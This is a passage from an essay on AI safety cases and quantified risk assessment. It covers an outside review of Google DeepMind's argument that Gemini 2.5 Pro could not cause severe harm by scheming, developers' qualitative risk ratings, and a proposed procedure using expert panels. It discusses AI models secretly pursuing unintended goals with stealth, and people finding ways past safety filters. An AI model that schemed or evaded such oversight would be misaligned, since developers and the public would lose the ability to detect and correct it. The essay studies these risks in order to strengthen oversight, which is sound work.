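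Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results because assessors reject an illogical case before calculating anything. If assessors did the calculation anyway, the method would multiply by the 0.01 percent and give a confidence close to zero. This answers the example, but the method has not yet been tested against cases that later proved right or wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it as a supplement to logical review, mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points.

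There is historical evidence both for and against using numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the words "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that risk assessment needs a quantified level of confidence. A sensible compromise is to state confidence as a range, such as 80 to 95 percent, and list the main doubts beside it.

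A more serious worry is that developers have an incentive to estimate low. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside challengers, and hope that their bias will offset the developer's, as a prosecutor's offsets a defence lawyer's. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers did not share the builders' wish to confirm that the system was safe. But the biases cancel out only if the two sides are evenly matched. A developer may have hundreds of engineers and all the data, while the challengers are a few part-time reviewers working from a published summary.

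Avoiding numbers does not remove the incentive, because a company can choose the word "low" as easily as a low number. Numbers also allow a check that words do not, because a regulator could require the same estimators to predict things that will soon be known, such as how many ways past the filters outside testers will find next quarter. A company whose predictions were always too favourable would lose credibility before anyone had to rely on its catastrophe estimate.

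Others think careful qualitative review protects people better than any calculation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that a safety case done badly becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They object that most work on AI safety cases begins when a model is nearly ready for release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not simply because it passed its tests. A probability elicited at the end of development cannot make up for neglecting risk earlier, but a panel that meets during development could influence training and design.

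### What outside reviewers asked of Google DeepMind

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a review of a real AI safety case can achieve without numbers. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Two had worked on the methods they applied, including Assurance 2.0, so the review is better evidence about Google DeepMind's case than about those methods.

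The reviewers recommend asking a developer how confident it is in its main claim, or at least which parts of its case it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers should form their own view before they see the answer. Google DeepMind had provided no confidence assessment, and the reviewers did not calculate a confidence level themselves, because the case still had unresolved defeaters.

The reviewers had a similar complaint about residual doubt, the doubt that remains when a developer decides to go ahead. Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters that it called important, but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company accepted the remaining risk, though it had neither estimated that risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

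The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison as in Good's measure. They reported their answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tests themselves, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers gave no figures because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The main dispute was also about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did this work found the process valuable but could make little direct use of the results.

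The reviewers' most damaging finding did not require a probability. They challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth by citing a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. They also cited a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, but this example is weaker because their definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion or 100 deaths.

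The lack of a threshold still limited what the reviewers could conclude. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm or set a target for reducing risk, so they could not say how strong the evidence needed to be. They found the faults in the argument through qualitative review, but they would have needed a threshold to judge whether a repaired argument was good enough. They were also unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. If it was only research, their standards may have been too demanding.

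### What developers report now

Leading developers' 2026 public risk reports rate catastrophic risk mostly in words, and none appears to rely on probabilities from a documented expert panel. Anthropic argued in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its broader rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

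Such ratings are hard to combine. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks Anthropic's August argument into factors that would be multiplied if they were numbers, with ratings such as "low", "somewhat low" and "very low". Nobody can multiply "low" by "somewhat low" and check whether the result is "low". Three "low" factors multiply to 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 10 percent, but to 1 in a million if it means 1 percent.

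Vague ratings also limit what a critic can say. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. METR saw non-public material for the review. If the rating had been 1 in 10,000, METR could have said whether the evidence supported 1 in 1,000 instead.

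OpenAI (2026) comes closer to using probabilities. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, it says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A regulator could ask who makes these estimates and how.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A company that did so without a credible way to estimate the risk could not tell whether it had exceeded a threshold, so it would need to adopt the thresholds and an estimation procedure together.

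### A procedure for using elicited numbers

A public authority should set the risk threshold, after hearing from experts and from the people who would bear the risk. It should say whether the threshold covers one model or all of a developer's models. Otherwise a developer could divide one risk among ten safety cases and keep each just below the threshold. The authority should also fix the pooling and decision rules in advance.

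Reviewers should first check the logic of the case and look for defeaters, so that the expert panel doesn't spend weeks on an argument with a missing step. An assessor whom the developer cannot dismiss should then choose the panel from people without a stake in the product.

The assessor should ask the panel for at least three numbers: the risk if the developer's argument is right, the probability that it is right, and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the panel's answers are 1 in 100,000, 90 percent and 1 in 500, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The total risk is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twice the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong. The system would pass if the developer strengthened the argument until the panel was about 95.5 percent confident in it, or added a safeguard that would still work if the argument failed and that reduced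 the risk in that case to 1 in 1,200. The developer should still look for reasonable improvements after the system passes, as under ALARP.

The developer should publish the questions, every individual estimate with its reasons, the experts' names and interests, the pooling rule, and any remaining defeaters. If some evidence must stay secret, the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case suggest that the developer say it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders. The assessor should also publish any earlier rounds of estimates, so readers can see whether the developer kept asking until it got a favourable answer.

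Every estimate needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. The reviewers' list includes a new version of the model, a jump in its abilities, a change in how people use it and new information about threats. It should also include the discovery that a safeguard was not working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a case from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations. An expert who estimated the risk during those months would probably have assumed the filters were running. When a listed event occurs, the assessor should put the affected questions to the panel again, and the developer should treat the claim as unsupported until the panel has answered.
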